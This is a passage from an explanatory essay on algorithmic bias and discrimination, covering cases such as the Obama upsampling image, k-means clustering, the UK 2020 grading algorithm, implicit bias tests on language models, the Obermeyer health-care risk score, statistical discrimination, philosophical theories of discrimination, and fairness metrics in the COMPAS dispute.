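In June 2020 a picture circulated on Twitter showing how software for sharpening photographs had turned a blurred but recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that such systems are biased when their data are biased. The network had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun wrote that if someone trained exactly the same system on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, was his best-known opponent in the argument that followed.

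LeCun's explanation is plausible, but in both versions of the thought experiment, everybody comes out looking like the majority in the training data. A blurred picture is compatible with many sharp faces, and the method has some way of choosing among them. If it favours the most common kind of face, it will misrepresent a minority wherever the pictures come from. Better data may still be the easiest remedy when it is available, but sometimes it isn't. Stinson remarks that for the Toronto school boards that sorted children alphabetically, correcting the data would mean forcing new surnames on people.

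Part of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. Some people use the word for the mathematics alone, which can't sensibly be called racist, and others use it for an entire computer system together with the institution that uses it. Stinson uses it for something in between, a set of rules for a specific task. Under this definition, the same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

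K-means, a standard method for clustering data, shows that a method's rules can be biased even when nothing is wrong with the data. It divides data points into $k$ clusters and places a centre in each, so that the points lie as close to their centres as possible overall. Stinson reports an example by Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) with a large, spread-out group and a small one some distance away. With $k = 2$, both centres end up inside the large group.

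To see why, imagine that a health service wants to build two clinics along a road. A hundred people live at kilometre 0, another hundred at kilometre 10, and four at kilometre 20. If the clinics stand at kilometres 0 and 10, the distances add up to $4 \times 10 = 40$ km, and the four people at the end of the road bear all of it. If instead one clinic stands at kilometre 5 and the other at kilometre 20, the four have a clinic at their door, but the other two hundred have 5 km to go, which makes 1,000 km. A program that minimises the total will choose the first plan. (Ordinary k-means squares the distances. That moves the second clinic to about kilometre 10.4, and the four are still almost as badly off.)

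Every address in this example is correct and nobody is missing from the data, so the disadvantage comes from the instruction to minimise the total. Ghadiri and colleagues changed that instruction, and in their example each group then got a centre of its own. But this does not settle whether the first plan discriminates, which depends on who the four people are and on whether the saving justifies their journey. Either way, the program favours large groups while doing what the developers asked, so this effect is hard to call a technical distortion.

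Stinson's third case is the algorithm that adjusted British school grades in 2020. On average, it raised the grades teachers had given at fee-paying schools and lowered those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Some students fell from an A* to a C and lost their places at elite universities. The data included every school's past results, and Stinson thinks exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. Using the past relationship between the two was also reasonable. Stinson blames the way the model tied each student's grade to the school's record. If a school had always failed a certain share of its students, the model failed the same share again, starting from the bottom of the class, regardless of their individual work.

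Stinson argues convincingly that the data were not the problem, but is less convincing about exactly where the bias arose. Stinson places it in model building rather than in the design of the algorithm, but deciding how closely to tie students to their school looks like a design decision too. Stinson concedes that one could quibble over the word "model".

### A bias that is written down nowhere

We may also fail to locate bias in a system because no single part contains it. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* demonstrates this with a program that predicts whether people are good or bad with computers. The program finds the five people in its records who are closest in age to the new person and assigns the label that most of them have. If the new person is 74 and the closest records are for people aged 69, 71, 73, 76 and 78, four of whom are labelled "bad with computers", the program gives the new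 person that label too.

The code measures distances and counts votes, and Johnson uses the same procedure to tell skis from snowboards. It contains no rule about old people, but it behaves as if it contained the rule that old people are bad with computers. Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit". If someone changed two of the five labels, the same code would give the opposite answer.

Johnson describes several ways the records might have come to look like this. The developer may have collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home to use social media. Or a prejudiced assistant may have mislabelled capable old people. But the records may also be a fair, correctly labelled sample of a society where older people have had less chance to learn, in which case there is no false record to correct.

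Hiding people's ages would not necessarily help either. Johnson imagines replacing age with trust in the television channel Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. The new program never receives anyone's age but still labels mainly older people as bad with computers. She calls this the proxy problem and argues that it has no purely algorithmic solution, because reducing a program's reliance on proxies tends to make its judgements less accurate.

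These examples support Johnson's functional account, on which biases settle what the evidence leaves open. In *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024), she adds that a bias is social if it takes someone's membership of a social group as input and gives a trait stereotypical of that group as output. A belief, an automatic association, or a distance formula with a set of records can each do this. On this account, a bias is something in the system, identified by what it does.

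Johnson thinks the mechanism matters. Her example is the assumption that men are dangerous. One person may hold it because they believe men share some hidden nature that makes them violent, and another because their perception has picked up a correlation, perhaps from films. Both will judge a stranger in the same way. Argument may change the first person's mind, but Johnson expects the second to need practice with counterexamples.

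### Bias as a disposition

In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. If bias is also a disposition, the hospital scale is biased even at night, when nobody uses it, because it would show 82 kg if an 80 kg patient stepped on it. Bias is then a state, but we can only describe it by the behaviour it would lead to. ISO/IEC define data bias in much this way, as properties of data that, if nobody addresses them, lead to systems performing better or worse for different groups.

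Some philosophers, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, understand human attitudes as patterns of dispositions. For example, a man may sincerely say that women are as good at science as men, but be slower to associate science with women than with men in a psychological test. The usual explanation is that he has two conflicting attitudes, one explicit and one implicit. Schwitzgebel would say that he only partly has the attitude he professes, because some of his dispositions fit it and others don't. Critics reply that this describes the pattern without explaining it. The same objection applies to machines, since an engineer who has to stop a model from rejecting women needs to know what in the model produces the rejections.

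The dispositional reading still has an advantage for AI, because it replaces the question "is this model biased?" with a series of questions about what the model does in given situations, which experiments can answer.

### Do internal associations predict behaviour?

If bias inside a model reliably produced biased behaviour, the choice of definition would matter less, because measuring one would be as good as measuring the other. For years many researchers on language technology assumed something like this. They measured and reduced bias in word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The usual measure is the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of male words and a set $B$ of female words, it computes

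$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If "office" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female ones, it scores +0.2. If "wedding" has 0.2 and 0.5, it scores −0.3. The test adds up the scores for a list of career words, subtracts those for a list of family words, and divides by a standard deviation to give an effect size.

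Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used hundreds of trained models to test the assumption that bias in word embeddings carries over to the applications built on them. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then built applications on the embeddings and checked whether the applications' behaviour changed to match. Some applications worked out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" is the farmer in a sentence about a farmer and a nurse. Others detected hate speech, in English and Spanish.

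They found no reliable correlation. The pronoun task came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for embeddings made with word2vec but no significant correlation for those made with fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. For the share of hate speech that the detectors caught, the correlation was moderately positive when word positions in the embeddings were changed after training, and moderately negative when the training text was changed. For gender bias in Spanish, no experimental condition gave a positive correlation.

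Before any adjustment, the English detectors built on fastText had a precision (the share of flagged messages that really are hate speech) 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men. Both methods had learned from English tweets, so the choice of method reversed the direction of the gap. This bears on LeCun's argument, and it seems to me better evidence for bias in algorithms than the photograph of Obama.

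Later work explains some of the disagreement between internal and behavioural measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment in which the two had agreed strongly, but took the internal measurement on a different set of sentences. The agreement disappeared, and one measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other ($r^2 = 0.025$). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-analysed Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment, taking the words for the internal measurement from the behavioural tests. Correlations for the pronoun task were now moderate to high, but those for hate speech remained small or absent. So an internal measurement can predict behaviour in a task that closely resembles it, but apparently predicts little about behaviour in other tasks.

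### Models that pass the obvious tests

Outsiders often cannot inspect a chatbot's internal representations. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted a psychological test that needs only prompts and answers. They tested eight models, now several generations old, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA2Chat-70B. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 under a different title.

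GPT-4 did well on existing tests of explicit bias. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question gave too little information for an answer. The new test gave a model two names or groups and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two next to each word. The score is the share of each group's assigned words that fit the stereotype, added across the two groups, minus 1, so 0 is neutral and 1 is a perfect stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which scores $8/8 + 8/8 - 1 = 1$. In another, it paired five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", which scores $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 \approx 0.43$.

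Bai and colleagues then looked at decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. On average, the models disadvantaged marginalised groups in these tasks, though less strongly than in the word test. As a rough comparison, dividing each published $t$ value by the square root of the number of responses puts the average 0.42 standard deviations from neutral for word associations and 0.22 for decisions.

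The word test predicted decisions better than embedding-based measures did, but still far from perfectly. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but decision bias seemed unrelated to model size. Models showed no significant bias on names of Asian and Hispanic origin in the word test but did in the decision tasks, so anyone who had used the word test to decide which groups to worry about would have missed both.

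Bai and colleagues' results show that the same model can behave even-handedly under one set of conditions and stereotypically under another, as one would expect on the dispositional reading. They do not show that the model is biased internally and only its behaviour is unbiased, because pairing words is also behaviour, and the study explicitly declines to speculate about mechanisms. The prompt also leaves no neutral option, so a model might complete the stereotype because the task seems to call for it. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same split in newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with minimal stereotyping when the question was direct and significant stereotyping when it was not.

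To get evidence about the inside of a model, researchers have to change something there and observe the effect. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a study of hiring with models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemma-2 27B. Prompts that told a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and of women over men. In the models whose internals they could edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions in the internal activity that correlate with race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was running. This reduced the differences to under 1% in most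 cases and below 2.5% in all cases.

This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation, but it is not quite evidence of a biased state. The edit removes information about who is Black or white, male or female, a little like covering the names on application forms. A model needs that information to favour one group, but it would also need it to counteract a disadvantage. These models favoured Black candidates over white ones, while GPT-4 had tended to recommend the white candidate for the better post in Bai and colleagues' job task. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but they make it risky to infer the direction of a bias in hiring from a word test.

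Newer models often reason at length before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces implicit bias in some cases but not in others. Reasoning does not change what a model learned in training, so if it lowers the model's measured bias, training alone did not determine how biased the answers would be.

### What each definition leaves out

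Street Bump might detect bumps equally well on every street and still put poorer neighbourhoods at a disadvantage, so someone who examined only the app could easily conclude that it was unbiased. ISO/IEC give a similar example, a program that ranks job applicants higher for years of continuous service. The rule puts carers at a disadvantage because they have taken time off work, a fact that nobody could find in the code. A definition that confines bias to the system's own state excludes such cases unless it counts the surrounding society as part of the system.

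Looking only at outcomes has the opposite weakness, because a bad method can give the right result by luck. The Public Discourse review of Kelly's book imagines a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city, which happens to be perfectly representative of the United States. The result is right, but the same method would probably give a wrong result in the next city. If the outcome also has to be unfair, as Friedman and Nissenbaum require, the definition excludes some harmful faults too. The hospital scale leads to an overdose for every patient and favours nobody, so it is not biased on their definition, even if it makes many people ill.

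Outcomes also reveal little about how to repair a system. Software at two universities could reject women at the same rate, at one because a programmer wrote a rule against them and at the other because the software learned from old admissions records. Deleting a line of code would fix the problem only at the first university.

Defining bias as a disposition avoids most of these difficulties, but anyone who uses this definition has to say which conditions count. Almost any language model will produce something sexist in response to some prompt, so that alone is not enough to call a model biased. A tendency to do so under the conditions in which people will actually use the model is a much more serious finding. However, testers can try only a sample of those conditions. GPT-4 scored 98% on questions with too little information to answer, but that score did not predict what it would do when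 asked to choose between an executive and a secretary.

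## Can a system be accurate and still discriminate, or inaccurate without discriminating?

Some systems make estimates that are systematically off, and others don't. Both kinds include systems that put people at a disadvantage connected with their membership of a social group and systems that don't.

| | Does not discriminate | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Not statistically biased | A flawless cancer test finds more malignant tumours in one group because that group has more of them | A US health-care program predicts costs correctly for Black and white patients, and sicker Black patients miss out on extra care |
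| Statistically biased | A hospital scale adds 2 kg to everyone's weight | Blood oxygen monitors are less accurate on dark skin and miss dangerous oxygen levels |

The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen invented the cancer test example in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*. In it, tumours are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients, so a program that never errs will recommend treatment for a much larger share of majority patients. The hospital could equalise the two shares only by misdiagnosing people. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged incomes to claim back welfare payments, is a documented case of error without discrimination.

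Some systems are hard to classify as discriminatory or not because nobody has published their error rates for different groups. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The model performed poorly, but these figures aren't broken down by group, so we can't tell from them whether it missed more cases in one group than in another.

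### Right about cost, wrong about need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people in the US each year.

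The researchers could see the software's inputs, its scores, what its makers had trained it to predict, and what later happened to the patients. They studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next.

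The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost \$35,541 and white patients \$34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients at the same scores.

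The reason is that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that patients may still lack transport or childcare, may distrust the health system, or may meet doctors who take their pain less seriously.

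A simplified example shows why a better cost model would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to \$2,000 of care for a white patient and \$1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost \$8,000, so a perfect forecast of cost will give them the same score.

So the program's place in the table depends on what one takes it to be estimating. It is unbiased as a forecast of cost, which was the label, and biased as an estimate of medical need, which was the target. Obermeyer and colleagues chose to compare illness at equal scores because need was what the hospital used the scores for. (They note that the various definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, a conflict that is also at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending software that ProPublica criticised.)

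### What happened when researchers changed the label

In the study's best-known result, a simulation, removing the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They measured illness using records from the year the scores were meant to predict, which no program could have had in advance.

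Models that could be used in practice produced a smaller change. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions, both without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients scoring in the top 3% on the cost model and 26.7% on the illness model. The illness model's top-scoring patients accounted for a larger share of all chronic conditions than the cost model's (14.8% against 10.5%), but a smaller share of total costs (12.1% against 16.5%).

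Doctors had the final say on many patients but corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

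New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they called the results discriminatory and unlawful "whether intentional or not", and told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that UnitedHealth defended the product. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said developers should check their predictions for parity before using a product on patients. This is good advice, but the software would have passed a check that compared predicted with actual costs.

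If a better label is unavailable, leaving out information can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used a synthetic copy of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One used everything available, and the other left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the second model enrolled more patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

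This is surprising, since extra information normally improves a prediction. Write $Y$ for the target, $Y'$ for the label, $Z$ for the extra piece of information and $X$ for everything else the model knows. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out $Z$ gives an equal or smaller mean squared error on the target if

$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)$$

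and the model's prediction is linear in $Z$. In words, among people who look the same otherwise, $Z$ goes with a higher label and a lower target, or the reverse. Their illustration is two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that learns from arrests will use the address to raise this person's score when it should lower it. If the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the problem disappears and more information is better again.

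### Discrimination with nothing to estimate

The alphabetical class lists in the Toronto area are a clearer example of an accurate system that discriminates than the health-care program, which someone could argue was simply biased about need. The school boards estimated nothing about the children, so no estimate could be too high or too low, and they presumably spelled and sorted the names correctly. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, still lost two weeks of school.

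Some children had to wait because there were too few teachers, and alphabetical order determined which ones. If the boards had assigned classes by lot, just as many children would have waited, but the wait would have had no connection with ethnic origin. Most Asian children did not have to wait, since only a small minority have surnames at the end of the alphabet. The group was disadvantaged because its members faced a higher risk of waiting.

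Stinson calls the outcome unforeseen but perhaps predictable, and is unsure whether it amounts to negligence.

### A fair estimate that fails strong applicants

Discrimination can also result from estimates that are right on average for each group. In 1977, the economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain analysed how this happens through statistical discrimination, in which decision-makers use facts about a group to judge individuals they know only imperfectly.

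Suppose that an employer tests applicants from two groups. Ability averages 50 points in both and is equally spread out. A test score $y$ is the applicant's ability $q$ plus a random error $u$. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(u)}$$

It is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other, perhaps because the test's authors tried out their questions mainly on people from the first group. If ability and errors both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of an applicant's ability is

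$$\hat q = r\,y + (1-r)\cdot 50$$

For an applicant who scores 80, this gives $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 50 = 77$ in the group with the reliable test and $0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 50 = 65$ in the other. The employer has made no mistake, because high scores are partly luck and luck matters more when the test is noisy. People who score 80 on the noisy test do have an average ability of 65. The estimates also average 50 in both groups, which matches the true average.

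Now take applicants whose ability really is 80. Their scores average 80 in either group, so their estimates average 77 in one and 65 in the other. The employer underrates them by 3 points in the first group and by 15 in the second. In general,

$$E(\hat q \mid q) - q = (1-r)(50-q)$$

so the employer also overrates weak applicants, and by more in the group with the noisy test. These errors cancel out in the group averages. Whether the procedure has a statistical bias therefore depends on whether $\theta$, the true value in the definition of bias, is the average ability of a group or the ability of one person.

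If the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 70, applicants need a score of about 72 in one group and 90 in the other. With a standard deviation in ability of 15 points, the employer will hire about 8% of the first group and 3% of the second, although both are equally able. (With a cut-off of 30, the noisy test would be an advantage, and the employer would hire 92% of the first group and 97% of the second.) Using one formula for everybody would not solve the problem, because applicants from both groups with a score of 80 would then get the same estimate, which would be too low for one group or too high for the other.

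### Is it discrimination to use an irrelevant criterion?

Lindloff and Siegert propose that a distinction between people is objectionable discrimination if it is based on characteristics irrelevant to the task. According to *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, irrelevance is perhaps the most common reason people give for objecting to discrimination.

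The Toronto case fits the proposal well, because the first letter of a surname has nothing to do with when a child should start school. But the definition also has to mention disadvantage, or it would cover the examination hall, where students were sorted the same way and no one was harmed.

The proposal has more trouble with proxies that are predictive. Past spending predicts future spending, so it was relevant to what the health-care program calculated. Lindloff and Siegert could reply that relevance should be judged against the target, not the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result supports this reply, since past costs and demographic details together made the model worse at finding ill patients. But the reply fails in the hiring example, because the test's reliability in each group is relevant to estimating ability. On this proposal, then, the employer does not discriminate, even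 though equally strong applicants have different chances because of their group.

The textbook chapter gives a similar case. Suppose that women are less likely than men to be strong enough to be firefighters. An applicant's sex is then relevant evidence, but most people would still object if a fire service rejected all women when it could give each applicant a fitness test. Relevance also depends on the employer's aims. An employer looking for people who will accept very low pay could treat any sign of desperation as relevant.

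In some cases even race is relevant, and using it benefits the disadvantaged group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a program that predicted patients' risk of disease. Family history records were less complete for Black participants, and without race the program underestimated their risk. Adding race made the estimates more accurate and raised the share of Black participants in the upper half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Lindloff and Siegert would call this a "good" bias. Adding race worked here because the fault was in one of the inputs. When the fault is in the label, it may not be enough. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict diabetes, with doctors' diagnoses as the label, although Black patients tend to see a doctor less often than white patients with the same health-related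 attributes. Even with race as an input, the model's scores were miscalibrated when the researchers checked them against blood tests as well as diagnoses.

Lindloff and Siegert's main example does not fit their definition either. They imagine a model that has learned from data on every child in the world and designs one curriculum for all of them. The data are fully representative, but the curriculum requires the same progress from a physically disabled boy and a girl who doesn't speak in certain situations as from everyone else. Lindloff and Siegert call this discrimination, but their definition covers only distinctions drawn along an irrelevant dimension. To include this case, it would also have to cover the failure to draw a relevant distinction.

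### Disrespect and demeaning treatment

Philosophers who study discrimination usually think something other than irrelevance makes it wrong. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong when it shows disrespect, because people should treat each other as moral equals and as autonomous individuals. A recruiter who gives less weight to the interests of Black applicants fails to treat them this way, no matter how accurate the recruiter's predictions are.

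Software has no attitudes, so Thomsen thinks accounts based on the discriminator's state of mind will often fit it poorly. But people choose the labels and decide what to do with the scores. Using cost as the label in the health-care program does not look disrespectful in itself, since it was standard across the industry. It would be harder to defend someone who had seen the figure of 48,772 excess conditions and left the program unchanged. The Toronto school boards would also be harder to defend if they had noticed the pattern in time and ignored it. In the hiring example, much depends on whether the employer could easily have learned more about an applicant before discounting a score the applicant had earned.

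Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that treating people differently is wrong if it demeans them by expressing that they are inferior, whatever anyone intended. Ordering a list by surname expresses nothing about Chinese-Canadians, so her account seems to clear the school boards. The verdict on the health-care program is less clear. A cost forecast expresses little about anyone's worth, but giving sicker Black patients a lower priority could express indifference to them in a country with a long history of neglecting Black patients.

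Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a slightly modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms. On this account, algorithmic discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, the demeaning message it sends, and the disrespectful behaviour it encourages by reinforcing stigma. In a few cases, it may therefore be morally neutral if it stays secret, since a secret practice sends no message. Sahlgren calls this conclusion striking but defends the theory, partly by arguing that secrecy violates other principles, such as accountability.

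Another account in the textbook chapter fits the health-care program better than either of these. On this account, discrimination can be wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice. Black patients received too little care, which kept their costs down, and their low costs then reduced their chances of extra care. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's attitude or on what the scores express, and it would apply even if the cost forecasts were perfect.

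### Does indirect discrimination do harm or only move it around?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and Thomsen extends this account to algorithms. Thomsen defines indirect discrimination by four conditions: the decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts members of a minority at a disadvantage, they are disadvantaged because they belong to the minority, and the treatment is morally bad in some respect. Thomsen argues that harm can explain why the treatment is bad.

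On this account, a worse result for one group is not always a harm. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If better training would have raised the minority figure without worsening results for the majority, the program harms the minority patients it needlessly misdiagnoses. If no method could have done better for the minority patients, Thomsen holds that the program does not harm them.

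Thomsen calls the main objection to the harm account "Musical chairs". If a university has 100 places and uses a program to rank hundreds of applicants, retraining the program can change who is rejected but not how many. The ranking therefore seems to do no additional harm, even if most of the rejected applicants belong to a minority. Yet some such rankings are surely discriminatory.

Thomsen replies that a rejection hurts some people more than others. Members of disadvantaged groups often have less money and fewer alternatives, so moving rejections from the majority to a minority can increase the total harm even if the number of rejections stays the same. Learning that an institution treats a group worse may also humiliate the group's members, including those who never applied, damage their trust and reinforce stereotypes about them.

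This reply works well for the health-care program. Its places were also limited, but a patient with five chronic conditions probably loses more by missing out than one with four, so the program increased the total harm rather than only shifting it between patients. That increase would have been just as great if the program had passed over sicker patients regardless of race. On this account, then, the case must count as discrimination because the program also added to a disadvantaged group's difficulties and distrust. Whether the hiring example counts as discrimination depends on whether applicants from the group with the noisy test have fewer other prospects.

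The Toronto case is the hardest for the harm account. A lottery would have left the same number of children waiting, and there is no obvious reason why two weeks without school should hurt a child named Zhang more than a child named Abrahams. Thomsen could still point to the resentment and loss of trust that followed once people noticed the pattern, but then the wrong would depend on publicity, much as it does in Sahlgren's theory. A lottery would seem fairer even if no one had ever noticed the pattern. Thomsen leaves room for this by claiming only that harm is one thing that makes indirect discrimination bad, and that there may be others.

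## Do fairness measures detect technical distortions?

People who audit a program usually start with a table that lists each person's group, the program's prediction and what happened afterwards, rather than with a theory of what makes discrimination wrong. The fairness measures they compute from this table expose technical faults that affect one group more than another. A fault that affects everyone equally leaves the measures unchanged, and most of them also miss faults in the records themselves.

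### Three families of measures

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) follows the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* in sorting fairness measures by three criteria. Here $G$ is a person's group, $D$ is the program's decision (1 if it flags the person) and $Y'$ is the label, or recorded outcome.

Independence requires the program to flag the same share of each group:

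$$P(D=1\mid G=a)=P(D=1\mid G=b)$$

Separation compares people from the two groups whose recorded outcome is the same:

$$P(D=1\mid Y'=y,\,G=a)=P(D=1\mid Y'=y,\,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

With $y=0$ this means equal false positive rates, and with $y=1$ equal false negative rates.

Sufficiency compares people about whom the program made the same decision, and requires the same share of them to have the property:

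$$P(Y'=1\mid D=d,\,G=a)=P(Y'=1\mid D=d,\,G=b)\quad\text{for } d=0 \text{ and } d=1$$

A flag is then right equally often in both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the property. If a program gives scores instead of flags, sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the property equally often in both groups. Calibration within each group is stricter, because the share of people with a given score who have the property must also match that score.

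The relevance of each criterion depends on the task. For medical tests, Grazioso and colleagues usually consider separation and sufficiency more relevant than independence, because an illness can be more common in one group than in another, as in Thomsen's cancer example.

### Calibrated scores with unequal errors

A hypothetical program gives each defendant in two groups of 1,000 a score of 0.8 or 0.2 for the risk of reoffending. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the court flags defendants who score 0.8.

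| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 200 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Low scores | 500 | 800 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

The average score equals the base rate in each group, 0.5 in group A and 0.32 in group B, so the average error is zero and the program has no statistical bias in either group. It also meets sufficiency. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, so the program fails separation. It also fails independence, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

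This program has no technical fault. It gives more people in group A a high score because more of them are high-risk, and in both groups a fifth of the people with a high score don't reoffend. Group A therefore has more false alarms. The false positive rate divides these by the number of people who don't reoffend, which is smaller in group A, so group A's rate is higher.

### The dispute over COMPAS

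The dispute over COMPAS, the program that US courts use to predict reoffending, had the same structure. COMPAS uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and friends, but does not ask about race. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the analysis behind ProPublica's charge of bias, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. They counted any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

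Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that "a given COMPAS score translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism" whatever the defendant's race (quoted by the philosopher Robert Long in *Fairness in machine learning*, 2020). ProPublica's own figures support this. Larson and colleagues report that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending for 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants, which appear to be positive predictive values. Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica had measured separation, while Northpointe was defending sufficiency.

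Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two demands conflict. Write $p$ for a group's base rate. Per person in the group, the program correctly flags $p(1-\text{FNR})$ people, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without the property, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

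$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

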